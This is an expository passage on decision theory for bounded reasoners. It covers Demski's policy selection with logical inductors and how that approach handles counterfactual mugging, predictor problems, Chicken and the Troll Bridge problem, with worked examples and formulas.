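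A Bayesian agent can get the \$57.50 by going back to its prior. It can still consult the prior because its current beliefs are the prior conditioned on what it has observed. A logical inductor's prices instead come from traders who have gained and lost money and who do more computation each day, and no fixed distribution yields those prices when conditioned on the theorems proved so far.

*Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to supply one. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits, and conditioning it on the theorems of a particular theory gives a logical inductor for that theory. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why the unconditioned version doesn't work as a prior for the mugging. A short program generates the digits of π, so a powerful universal inductor gives far more probability to a string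 that keeps following them than to one that follows them for a long time and then departs. It therefore predicts the digits well before it is conditioned on any arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which mathematical theory it is in, but the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output.

### Choosing early and acting late

Abram Demski's proposal replaces the missing prior with an earlier state of the same market. It appears as a sketch in *Predictable Exploration* and in full in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017. The agent faces a series of decision problems numbered by $n$. It also has a stopping function $f(n)$, which is much smaller than $n$. Demski's example is $f(n)=\log n$. Writing $m$ for $f(n)$, the agent deals with problem $n$ as follows:

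1. It runs the inductor for $m$ steps.
2. It uses the prices of day $m$ to estimate the utility of each candidate policy, and chooses the policy with the highest estimate. On occasional exploration rounds it picks a candidate at random.
3. It runs the inductor on to day $n$.
4. It feeds the prices of day $n$ to the chosen policy and takes the action that comes out.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{S}_n$ for the set of candidates,

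$$\text{best}_n=\underset{p\,\in\,\mathcal{S}_n}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x)\mid f(x)=m\,\wedge\,\text{policy}(x)=p\big),$$

$$\text{policy}_n=\begin{cases}\text{random}(\mathcal{S}_n) & \text{if exploration}_n\\ \text{best}_n & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad A(n)=\text{policy}_n(\mathbb{P}_n).$$

Each candidate $p$ is a program that takes a market state as input and outputs an action. One candidate takes the action with the highest expected utility as computed on day $n$, which is ordinary logical-inductor decision theory. The agent can therefore still act on its latest beliefs if its early beliefs favour doing so. Another candidate, for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates with a probability slightly above the day-$n$ price of "the other player cooperates". Both programs are short and leave nearly all the computation to the later market. Their simplicity matters because, as *Predictable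 Exploration* points out, a market could not reason about every possible function from market states to actions. Policies that respond to a few important prices are more manageable.

The first formula contains $x$ instead of $n$. Suppose that $f(n)$ is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, and that the agent faces problem 1,500,000. Then $m$ is 20, and on day 20 the market may not yet trade any sentence that mentions a number as large as 1,500,000. So the agent estimates how well a policy does on an unspecified problem $x$ for which $f(x)=20$, which covers every problem from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, because the policy runs on the prices of day $n$ and can look up sentences about the actual problem. He also lets the traders use exponential instead of polynomial time, so that even the early market has sensible prices for sentences somewhat longer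 than $m$.

Paul Christiano asked how this differs from UDT 2, in which the agent itself decides how long to think before settling on a program. Demski replied that his version is precisely defined and only "mostly updateless", and that $f$ determines how updateless it is.

On day $n$, the agent could not meaningfully ask what would have happened under another policy. It selected its policy long ago and the result is a known fact, so conditioning on any other policy gives $0/0$ again. The question makes sense on day $m$, because the selection takes that day's prices as input, so its result cannot be among the facts used to set them. Traders will still try to predict the result. If one policy is much better than the others, they will predict well, and the price of "the agent chooses $p$" for a poor candidate $p$ could fall to almost zero.

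Exploration keeps that price above a minimum. If the agent explores in one round out of 100 and draws evenly from 50 candidates, it selects each candidate with a probability of at least 0.02%. This minimum holds only if the market on day $m$ cannot predict the exploration, so Demski makes exploration depend on that market's prices, much as the agent in the five-and-ten problem explored whenever the price of an action fell too low. A market that has run for more than $m$ steps can predict the exploration.

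### Growing the set of policies

Any fixed list might omit the best policy, so the set $\mathcal{S}_n$ has to grow with $n$, but slowly. Suppose the market takes 100 days to reach a good estimate for a newly added policy, and the set doubles every 10 days. Each policy's estimate eventually becomes accurate, but on any given day only about one policy in 1,024 has been in the set long enough, and the rest have poor estimates.

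Choosing the highest estimate makes this worse. If 1,000 new policies would each bring a utility of 0.50, and their estimates scatter around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.66. The policy with that estimate would then be chosen over an older policy that would bring 0.60 and has an accurate estimate.

Demski argues that a trader would profit from this overvaluation, which is a reason to expect it not to last. Let $\delta$ be the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the utility the chosen policy actually yields, here 0.16. A trader in a logical inductor must bet by amounts that vary continuously with the prices, so it can't bet only on the policy with the highest estimate, but it can bet on all policies with estimates within some margin $\gamma$ of the highest. With $\gamma=0.05$, the trader sells conditional contracts on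 the utility of every policy with an estimate of 0.61 or more. The agent carries out one of these policies, and the bets on the others are void. The trader sold the remaining contract at 0.61 or higher and pays out 0.50 on average, so it gains at least $\delta-\gamma=0.11$ a round, leaving aside the rare exploration rounds. Since such gains can't accumulate forever in a logical inductor, the overvaluation has to shrink.

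The set of policies must grow slowly enough for the trader to have time to go through all of it. Demski does not calculate the permitted rate but thinks it quite likely that one exists.

This trader corrects the market's estimates only for policies near the top of the ranking, and only on average. The market loses nothing in the long run from one bad estimate in a single round. More importantly, the trader has no effect on a policy that the market undervalues. Suppose a policy would bring 0.90 but has an estimate of 0.30, far outside the trader's margin. A different trader could buy contracts on it at 0.30, but those contracts would be void, as they were for the undervalued \$10 bill. Choosing an overvalued policy exposes the error, but an undervalued policy isn't chosen, so only exploration can correct its estimate.

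In this proposal, the values of unchosen policies are prices from day $f(n)$. Traders' losses would correct a wrong price, but traders lose money on it only when the agent carries out that policy. The relocation argument therefore applies to undervalued policies, except to the extent that the agent tries them out.

### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

In Demski's first main case, Omega's coin is a digit of π that the market can compute by day $n$ but not by day $f(n)$. An even digit counts as tails, where Omega asks for the \$100, and an odd digit as heads.

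The candidates include "pay when asked" and "take whatever action has the highest expected utility on day $n$". On day $f(n)$, no trader can predict the digit, and even digits have turned up about as often as odd ones, so "the digit is even" trades at around 50 cents. Paying when asked is therefore worth \$4,950, as with the physical coin. The other candidate is worth nothing, because it would have computed the digit by day $n$ and would refuse to pay, since paying loses \$100. So the agent selects "pay when asked". It then runs the inductor to day $n$ and learns that the digit is even, but the selected program still pays.

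Paying can have positive expected value even if the early market has some information about the digit. If the market gives probability $q$ to an even digit, paying is worth $10{,}000-10{,}100q$ dollars, which is positive as long as $q$ is below about 0.99. But the digit must be too hard for the early market's traders to compute. If $f(n)$ is $\log n$, a trader whose time is exponential in $f(n)$ can take a number of steps that is some power of $n$, which is enough to calculate the $n$th digit of π but not the digit at position $2^n$.

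The same reasoning applies to Garrabrant's hidden bit. The agent's market does not contain $b_n$ on day $f(n)$, so if its estimates are accurate, the agent selects the policy worth \$57.50 in the table above and carries it out once it knows the bit.

An instruction to ignore the digit would not be enough, because the agent sometimes benefits from using it. Suppose someone offers the agent an even bet of \$100 on whether the digit is odd or even, and lets it calculate first. Ignoring the digit is worth nothing on average, while a policy of betting on whichever side has the higher price in the later market is worth \$100. A policy can use the digit in one situation and disregard it in another, and the early market's prices can reflect the advantage of both before the digit has been calculated.

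The \$4,950 also depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which is less clear than with a physical coin. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the problem has no definite meaning, because if the digit is odd, the agent would have discovered this when it checked, so there is no fact about what it would have done after verifying that the digit was even. Someone in the same discussion suggested that Omega look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay", and go by the shorter one.

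Policy selection lets Omega use a more direct method. The agent's policy is a program that takes prices as input, so Omega can run it on prices set as if the digit were even and observe the output. The agent still has to believe that Omega does something like this and, as with the physical coin, it can test that belief only in rounds where it had a policy of paying.

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes an earlier attempt to get this result by choosing the strategy with the best average over a sequence of similar problems. With successive digits of π, the strategy of paying averages \$4,950. But someone could list only the problems with even digits, and then the same strategy averages −\$100, although the agent's situation in each problem hasn't changed. Demski sees an advantage in policy selection because it doesn't need such an arbitrary sequence. Policy selection still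 depends somewhat on the sequence, however, because past rounds affect the market's prices. If every past digit was even, the early price of "the digit is even" approaches a dollar, and the agent refuses to pay.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out whether the second box is full. Surprisingly, this ability hurts the agent.

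*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a version for agents that rely on proofs, and credits an earlier formal model to Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent searches through all proofs in PA, a weaker set of axioms for arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that some action brings \$1,001,000, then \$1,000,000, then \$1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action it finds such a proof for.

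- The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome by tracing it step by step.
- If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes brings \$1,001,000, and it takes both.
- If the box is empty, the best the agent can find is a proof that taking both brings \$1,000, and it takes both.
- ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor discovers that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the second one empty.

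The agent gets \$1,000. If the two swap proof systems and search limits, so that the agent searches a limited number of ZFC proofs, it can no longer work out in advance what the predictor will do. But it can still prove that the predictor will be right, so it takes one box and gets \$1,000,000.

With logical inductors, the predictor is the agent's market at some intermediate day $g(n)$. It might fill the box if that market assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box, or put in money in proportion to that probability. Suppose the predictor runs for 1,000 steps and the agent for 1,500,000. An agent that acts on its final prices knows the predictor's output, which is already fixed, and taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more whatever that output is. The agent learns to take both, and the predictor learns to expect this.

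An agent that selects its policy on day 20 is in a better position, because the market hasn't yet computed the prices of day 1,000 and what is in the box is still uncertain. The market does have evidence that the predictor tends to be right about policies, so its prices make a full box likely given a policy of taking one box, and an empty box likely given a policy of taking both. The agent therefore selects the policy of taking one box. By day 1,000 the predictor has had time to repeat the agent's first 20 days of calculation, see which policy it selected and fill the box. On day 1,500,000 the agent knows that the box is full, and its program takes only that box.

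The predictor can also repeat the exploration step, because exploration is unpredictable only to the day-20 market. When the agent tries out a policy, the predictor responds to that policy, so exploration does not mislead the agent as it did in the five-and-ten game with the bonus.

The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. With the 95% cutoff, the agent does best by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, which gains it up to \$50 on average without losing the million. If the money is proportional to the probability of taking one box, each percentage point of taking both boxes gains \$10 and costs \$10,000, so the agent always takes one box. Both results require $f(n)$ to be well below $g(n)$. An agent that selected its policy on day 5,000 would already have the predictor's answer and would take both boxes.

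Stopping early does not help the proof-based agent in the same way. According to *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that always cut its search short could get the million, but it would have to give up longer searches in problems where they are useful. To decide case by case when to stop, it would need to reach a point in its search where it could prove both that the predictor could still foresee its action if it acted now and that the predictor's conclusions are reliable. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a point exists.

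Part of the difficulty is that a bounded agent that acts on proofs either finds the proof it needs within its budget or doesn't, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes. A logical inductor can have intermediate degrees of confidence. It can become more confident in a stronger system based on that system's record of correct answers, without a proof that the system is sound.

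### Demski's verdict

Demski also reports that the agent takes the \$10 in the five-and-ten problem because it explores, and that it resists XOR blackmail, in which a predictor's threatening letter tempts the agent to pay for nothing. All these results concern the agent's long-run behavior, which takes longer to emerge when $f(n)$ is small.

Even so, he calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". It works if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns whatever it ought to be updateless about, but the method includes no way to determine when that is. He still thinks it deserves attention because he knows of no other trick that solves as many of these problems at once.

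He is also unsure whether the agent would remain content with its choice, because once it has selected a policy it is locked in, even if it later finds a better one. He suspects one can prove a partial result. A policy that would replace itself with another, equally fast program if it could might instead look up what the later market expects that program to do, and do the same. But nothing guarantees that the policy chosen on day $f(n)$ will be sophisticated enough to do this.

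Someone who writes down a decision problem can see how the outcome depends on the agent by putting in different agents and comparing the results. The agent is part of the problem and can't do this, so many proposals look for the correct account of what would happen if it acted differently. Demski doubts that there is one. He thinks the agent has only ordinary conditional beliefs, which differ at each stage of its reasoning. On day 20, it treats the contents of Newcomb's second box as dependent on the policy it selects. On day 5,000, it treats them as a fixed fact that no choice affects. Both sets of beliefs come from the same market, and he sees nothing that marks either as the right one, although the beliefs at some stages have most of the properties that people want from such an account.

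## How early to stop, and what early beliefs know

If an agent selects its policy after learning the digit of π, it is too late, because paying Omega then looks like a plain loss. But if the agent selects too early, the probabilities it uses to rank its policies may contain very little information.

The logical induction criterion offers almost no protection against choosing a policy too early. A market can satisfy it even if its prices are nonsense for the first 1,000 days. With $f(n)=\log_2 n$, rounded down, an agent that used this market would choose its policy using nonsense prices in every problem numbered below $2^{1001}$, or about $2\times10^{301}$. Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that the agent could still choose to think for longer if its early beliefs reflected how poor they were. The criterion doesn't guarantee that they will.

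### What a slower stopping function costs

If $f$ grows more slowly, the early market has less time to compute, so the agent can be updateless about easier facts. The table compares three stopping functions, with values rounded down. It assumes, for illustration, that the market's estimates for policies become sensible on day 20. As in Demski's proposal, the early traders may use time exponential in $f(n)$.

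| Stopping function | Day of choice for problem 1,500,000 | First sensible choice | Digits the early market can't compute when $n$ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,224 | Problem 400 | Those that take $2^n$ steps |
| $\log_2 n$ | 20 | Problem 1,048,576 | Those that take $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps or more |
| $\log_2\log_2 n$ | 4 | A problem whose number has 315,653 digits | Those that take $n$ steps or more |

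Suppose Omega's coin is a digit that takes $n$ steps to compute. Only the agent in the bottom row pays, and only after getting through an absurd number of problems. Demski considers this a real trade-off, writing in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that an agent can accept the mugging for easier digits only if it also accepts crazier possibilities.

In some cases no stopping function works, because the market learns things in the wrong order. Suppose it can compute a certain digit by day 10 but doesn't learn how Omega behaves until day 1,000. The agent has to choose before day 10 to avoid knowing the digit, but it has no sound beliefs about Omega by then. Demski's long-run results avoid this case because the digits get harder to compute as $n$ grows while Omega's behavior stays the same. For large enough $n$, there is a day when the market has learned how Omega behaves but can't yet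 compute the digit.

Demski gives an example in which even the first day may be too late. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is costly, but the agent would rather do it than never have existed. It will choose a policy of planting them only if it doesn't yet know that it exists when it makes the choice. If its starting axioms describe the agent itself, or its data include its own sensory input, it can infer that it exists before it chooses a policy.

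### Letting an even earlier stage decide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in reply to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the agent could first run the market to day $f(f(n))$. The prices of that day would determine how to use the prices of day $f(n)$, which would determine how to act on day $n$. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm, the prices of day 4 would determine how the agent uses the prices of day 20 to choose a policy for problem 1,500,000.

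This could help if the agent learns something between day 4 and day 20 that it would do better to ignore, since the day-4 market could exclude it in advance. But the day-4 market has to recognise what to exclude, and day 4 is also when the agent in the bottom row of the table makes its choice. The agent could have relied on the day-4 prices directly if they are sensible, and if they are nonsense, they may give the day-20 market bad instructions. Martín Soto, who had tried several levels of delegation in joint work with Demski, gave Ngo a similar answer. Each extra level adds protection against harmful knowledge but also more silly decisions by a very early selector, and it is still unclear how fast $f$ should grow.

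Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and settle its response as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the market's initial beliefs are too poor to detect them.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty is general. An agent generally can't avoid it by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the agent has already lost the benefit of committing in ignorance, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. There is an exception when the agent can foresee exactly where a fact will be useful, though it usually can't. For example, if a digit of π could matter only in a television quiz, the agent could commit to computing it there and forgetting it afterwards.

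Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing on decision theory prompted Dai's proposal, objected that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the problem is what the earlier self wants. That self must judge in advance whether an action should depend on a piece of information, and no rule for judging this works for all early beliefs the agent might have.

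Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He thought an AI that is too updateless could give up control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much could miss chances to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in a multiverse.

### Source code that depends on the policy

Perhaps the agent could get its beliefs about unchosen policies from facts about programs instead of from early prices. Jessica Taylor proposes a way to do this in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. A robot reads its source code, program A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X. If it asks what would have happened had it taken Y with the same code, it has to imagine that A outputs Y, which is mathematically impossible.

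Taylor solves this by letting the code vary with the policy. A robot that would take Y after reading its code must have some other code, say program B, so it would have read B instead of A. The robot can then imagine a different policy without contradiction. But what it reads now depends on what it would do later, which makes such situations harder to analyse.

To value a policy in this way, the agent needs to know which programs carry out which policies. Demski replied that a logically updateless agent has no reason to trust its beliefs about this. Finding out what a program does takes reasoning, and an agent that uses the results has updated on them. So the agent either relies on poor beliefs about code or is no longer logically updateless. Taylor chose the second option, with an agent that is updateless about what it observes but not about what it computes. She added that the agent would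 still have to learn a good model of how the world responds to policies, as it would on any approach.

Demski also doubted that worlds in which the agent has different code are a useful guide to this one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right after the same experience. One such program might contain an exception that makes it go right if it has taken at least $N$ turns and no more than $1/N$ of them were to the right. Suppose that a tenth of the worlds that produce these exception programs have very high rewards. By about $N=10$, at least one exception program is likely to be in a high-reward world, and the agent goes right in order to be that program. It goes right again whenever its share of right turns drops to a tenth, so it never learns to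 go left more than about 90% of the time.

Demski admitted that this argument was loose. Taylor answered that the alternative is stranger, since it requires the agent to imagine that a program known to maximise its reward goes right anyway. Demski later found her idea more plausible, though he still expected it to fail in the way he had sketched.

### Starting from the answer

Policy selection is supposed to use the agent's early ignorance to provide beliefs about options the agent will not take. In an earlier proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski instead assumes that the agent already has correct beliefs about those options and tries to derive a substitute for updatelessness from them.

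The assumption is a trusted set of axioms giving the utility the agent would have received if it had followed another strategy. This solves the five-and-ten problem by assumption, but not the mugging. If the digit is even, the axioms correctly state that paying loses \$100, because paying can't make the digit odd. So even with a complete solution to the untaken-action problem, the agent would still refuse to pay Omega.

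This is why Demski's agent uses averages over a sequence of problems. It has a finite list of strategies and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. At each problem it calculates what every strategy would have averaged so far and switches only if another strategy beats its current one by more than $\varepsilon$. He proves that the agent's long-run average comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy's if the averages converge and later good play can make up for early mistakes. Once the averages have settled, no other strategy can gain a new lead of $\varepsilon$, so the agent stops switching, and its early rounds no longer affect the long-run average.

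This method doesn't rely on poor early beliefs, because the agent estimates the averages with the latest state of the market. The agent only acts as though it didn't know which problem in the sequence it faces. But the method can't solve the untaken-action problem, because it needs the solution as an input. It also fails when one early decision has permanent effects, because the agent ignores them.

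### What it would mean for the digit to be different

Universal inductors raise a doubt about whether "updateless about a digit" has a clear meaning. Consider a smaller mugging, in which Omega asks for \$1 if the digit is 0 and gives \$2 if it is 1, provided that the agent would have paid. A powerful universal inductor can already predict the digit. If the digit is 0, it values a policy of paying at about −\$1 and refuses. If the digit is 1, it values the same policy at about \$2 and adopts it, almost certain that it will never have to pay. The agent gets this seemingly good result by knowing the digit. The argument doesn't apply to digits too hard for the inductor to predict, which are the ones an early market needs.

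The other difficulty is that Omega can run the agent's policy on prices altered to make the digit look different, but it isn't clear which prices to alter. Some traders may compute π by a standard method, and others by a disguised method that Omega doesn't recognise. Suppose the digit is really 1 and Omega tries to make it look like 0. If the market relies mostly on recognisable traders, the digit will look like 0 and the agent will refuse to pay. If it relies mostly on disguised ones, the price of 1 will stay high, so the agent can tell that it is inside Omega's calculation and will agree to pay. The agent whose market relies on disguised traders therefore gets the \$2 and the other doesn't, although they differ only in how their traders do arithmetic.

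Omega can avoid this by acting before anyone can compute the digit. It estimates the probability that the agent will pay if the digit is 0, and commits to giving the money with that probability if the digit is 1. Later everyone computes the digit, and if it is 0, the agent pays or refuses. This version requires no false mathematics, and a policy of paying is best if Omega's estimate depends on the agent's policy. But it works only if the agent chooses its policy before it knows the digit, so we must ask again how good its beliefs are at that point.

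### Several agents that all commit early

Committing early gives an agent an advantage over one that waits and responds. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses \$10 and the other wins \$10. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If both go straight, each loses \$100. An agent that visibly commits to going straight wins \$10 against an opponent that sees the commitment and sensibly swerves.

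Now suppose both agents choose from early beliefs, and each believes that if it commits to going straight, the other will swerve with 95% probability. Committing then has an expected value of $0.95\times10-0.05\times100=4.50$ dollars, while swerving earns at most \$0, so both commit and each loses \$100.

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and neither would gain by changing alone. The agents need to know which equilibrium they are in, and Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that agents normally learn this. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium rely on repeated play, either real or imagined. Agents that choose late can use this experience to predict each other, but agents that all choose from early beliefs have given up that experience. Learning doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because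 repeated games have many equilibria, some very bad for everyone.

An updateless agent can coordinate with itself, as when it pressed the green button twice, because it consults the same prior each time. Two agents don't share a prior in this way. Long experience of the same world may make their beliefs similar, but they set that experience aside when they choose early.

Agents may also compete through their choice of stopping function. An agent with a smaller $f(n)$ commits first, and the other has to respond to it, so each has a reason to stop sooner. But choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and the sooner the agents stop, the less thought they can give it. Demski calls this a race to make the most uninformed decision. Soto adds that merely thinking about the opponent can hurt an agent, because if it works out that the other will go straight, it may then feel forced to swerve.

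In 2019 Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but he no longer thought so about computations, though he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. A commenter on Soto's post favoured the same approach because such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in muggings with logical coins. Soto replied that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they compute.

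### Learning to be updateless

According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), updatelessness about observations has a similar problem. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another \$100 because of the same coin toss. Under the agent's prior, always paying is as good a bargain as paying once, so an updateless agent pays forever for the sake of a coin result that never happened.

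An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior also includes strange worlds. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing deals like Omega's. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, and no amount of experience there changes its mind. So the standard claim that updateless agents pay Omega assumes that somebody has already removed such worlds from the prior.

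One remedy Demski considers is Eventual Learning. At time $t$, the agent applies the policy rule using beliefs updated on everything it had observed by some earlier time, which keeps advancing. This is much like the stopping function, but applied to observations. If the earlier time is $\log_2 t$ weeks, an agent that sees the coin in week 10 keeps paying until week 1,024 and loses \$101,400 before it stops. It can still pay Omega on new coins if the delay is long enough. Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn, and he doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality. He leaves open whether some rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent both learn and pay.

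One objection is that an agent that knows it will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent that. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on its effective behaviour. But the agent judges this by its own prior, and they call the "prior" of an agent that reasons under computational uncertainty terrible, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They also say that the version of UDT that Soto and Demski built on logical induction in 2023 is not very good.

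They want an agent whose bad early beliefs do limited damage. They suggest that it act as if it had updated, unless it believes that its choice after one observation affects what happens after other observations. Early beliefs would then matter only for links between cases, such as between paying after tails and Omega's gift after heads.

For a logical inductor, the observation is the whole list of a day's prices, and a sentence stating that list is far longer than any sentence priced that day. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction extends the probabilities to these long sentences, so each change in prices counts as an ordinary update. Soto proposed the further condition that, to the extent the agent believes something about all cases, it should believe it about each particular case, including cases that only a very long sentence can describe. This would let the agent evaluate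 an unfamiliar policy by applying general beliefs to it. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these are enough for a workable UDT 1.0, but they haven't proved it.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops one of the most demanding assumptions of their theorem about UDT 1.0, that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. The new agent instead learns these values over many rounds with Oesterheld and colleagues' auction method, and the estimated gain from modifying itself shrinks to zero on average. The result still needs an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, for example that they are statistically independent. A weaker assumption is enough if the agent doesn't have to reach the best overall policy. To guarantee the best policy without any such assumption,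 the agent has to explore.

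## Trying out policies, and the Troll Bridge problem

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski's agent takes the \$10 in the five-and-ten problem only because it occasionally tries out a random candidate policy. Choosing a policy early contributes nothing to this result. If the early market undervalued the policy of taking the \$10, nothing but these random trials would correct it.

Rare trials also give rough estimates. A conditional price is a ratio, and as *Musings on Exploration* points out, dividing by a small probability magnifies small errors in the numerator. Suppose the agent tries a policy in 0.02% of rounds, and the price of "the agent picks this policy and gets utility 1" is wrong by only 0.01 cents. The conditional estimate is then wrong by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

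### Random to the early market, predictable to others

To keep exploration unpredictable to the market that selects the policy, Demski diagonalises against that market, which means constructing a sentence whose truth the market cannot confidently predict. The agent explores exactly when a sentence $E$ is true, and $E$ states that the market on day $f(n)$ prices $E$ below one cent. A price below one cent makes $E$ true and a higher price makes it false, so the price settles near one cent, as the price of an avoided action did under epsilon-exploration. Similar sentences with a threshold of 50 cents work as coin tosses, and six of them can pick one of 64 policies.

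Anyone with the time to run the market to day $f(n)$ can look up these prices and work out which policy the agent is trying. Demski wanted others to foresee the exploration because unpredictable exploration had misled the agent in Garrabrant's bonus game. His first idea in *Predictable Exploration* was to keep exploring over actions, but on an easily predicted schedule. This has two faults. The agent's own market can predict the schedule too, so its beliefs about the other actions may again be undefined or worthless. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates gives the other player a reason to defect, so it learns that cooperating leads to bad outcomes. Using an earlier market to choose removes the first fault, and exploring over policies is meant to remove the second.

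With both changes, the predictor in the bonus game only has to be more powerful than the agent's early market, not the agent itself. The predictor can then respond to the policy being tried, and the agent learns that a policy of taking the \$5 pays more.

Demski's main example for the prisoner's dilemma is a policy he calls NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. Suppose the players get \$2 each if both cooperate and \$1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that NicerBot estimates accurately and adds one percentage point. An opponent that always defects then averages \$1.02, one that always cooperates gets \$2, and one that cooperates 99% of the time averages \$2.01. An opponent that can see the agent trying out NicerBot therefore has a reason to cooperate nearly always, and the agent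 learns that NicerBot does well.

Demski admits that this account has gaps. Opponents that use a logical inductor to choose between actions will defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might defect against NicerBot and reward only a much more generous policy, so that the agent learns to be more generous.

Exploring over policies also lets the agent learn the value of being unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. An agent would lose if it predictably tried heads or predictably tried tails. But it can predictably try a policy of choosing at random and discover that this policy breaks even.

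### A troll that punishes exploration

All of this assumes that a policy does as well when the agent selects it for its merits as when the agent tries it out. In the Troll Bridge problem, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, it doesn't. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent crosses because of its exploration rule:

$$U(n)=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if the agent stays on its side}\\ 0 & \text{if it crosses while exploring}\\ 10 & \text{if it crosses otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

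An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. Every explosion confirms the agent's belief, although it would get 10 if it crossed without exploring. Exploration doesn't correct the mistake because the agent's only evidence about crossing comes from the rounds that the troll punishes.

An agent that starts with the opposite belief crosses on purpose and collects 10 each time. Demski argues that even this agent will eventually stop crossing, because of a proof it finds.

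The proof uses Löb's theorem, which is also behind the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. By this theorem, a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only if it can also prove $P$. Suppose the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", and let $S$ be the sentence "if $S$ is provable, then $P$ is true". If $S$ is provable, the system can also prove that $S$ is provable. Together these prove $P$, so by the supposition $P$ is true. This reasoning proves that if $S$ is provable, then $P$ is true, which is $S$ itself. The system can therefore prove both $S$ and that $S$ is provable, and $P$ follows.

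Now let $C$ be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem $n$, its utility is 0". Demski's sketch runs as follows:

1. Suppose the theorem prover has found a proof of $C$ by day $f(n)$, when the agent selects its policy.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either it is exploring, or the policy with the highest estimate told it to cross.
3. That policy can't have told it to cross. If $n$ is large enough, the early market's prices respect the proof of $C$, so the market expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying.
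4. So the agent is exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is 0.
5. This shows that if there is a proof of $C$ by day $f(n)$, then $C$ is true.
6. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $C$ without supposing anything.
7. The early market can tell whether $n$ is large enough by checking whether its own beliefs are close enough to consistent. Once it has the proof, the agent crosses only when it explores.

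The proof assumes only that an explosion is worse than staying, so it would work equally well if an explosion were worth 4.99 and a safe crossing were worth a million. The agent therefore isn't weighing a risk. It also won't find an error in $C$ afterwards, because once it decides not to cross, it crosses only when exploring, which makes $C$ true.

A slower stopping function helped with the mugging, but here it only delays the failure if it keeps growing. Stopping the market early enough avoids the proof, but a growing $f$ eventually passes the day on which the proof appears. Suppose that is day 30. With $f(n)=\log_2 n$, the agent crosses until about problem 1.07 billion and then stops crossing. With $\log_2\log_2 n$, it stops crossing at a problem whose number has about 323 million digits. A function that never passed day 30 would avoid the proof, but the agent would then choose its policies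 from the same few early markets forever.

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, though he was fairly sure of its conclusion. Paul Christiano doubted it. He warned that "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem both need great care. The usual form of the theorem sets no time limit on proofs, but step 1 does. He suggested testing the argument on a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favors crossing. Demski answered that if prices jump to a dollar as soon as a sentence is proved, such a trader would lose all its money once the proof appeared. He expected an ordinary logical inductor to behave in much the same way, but agreed that the difference might block the proof.

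### Whether the test is fair

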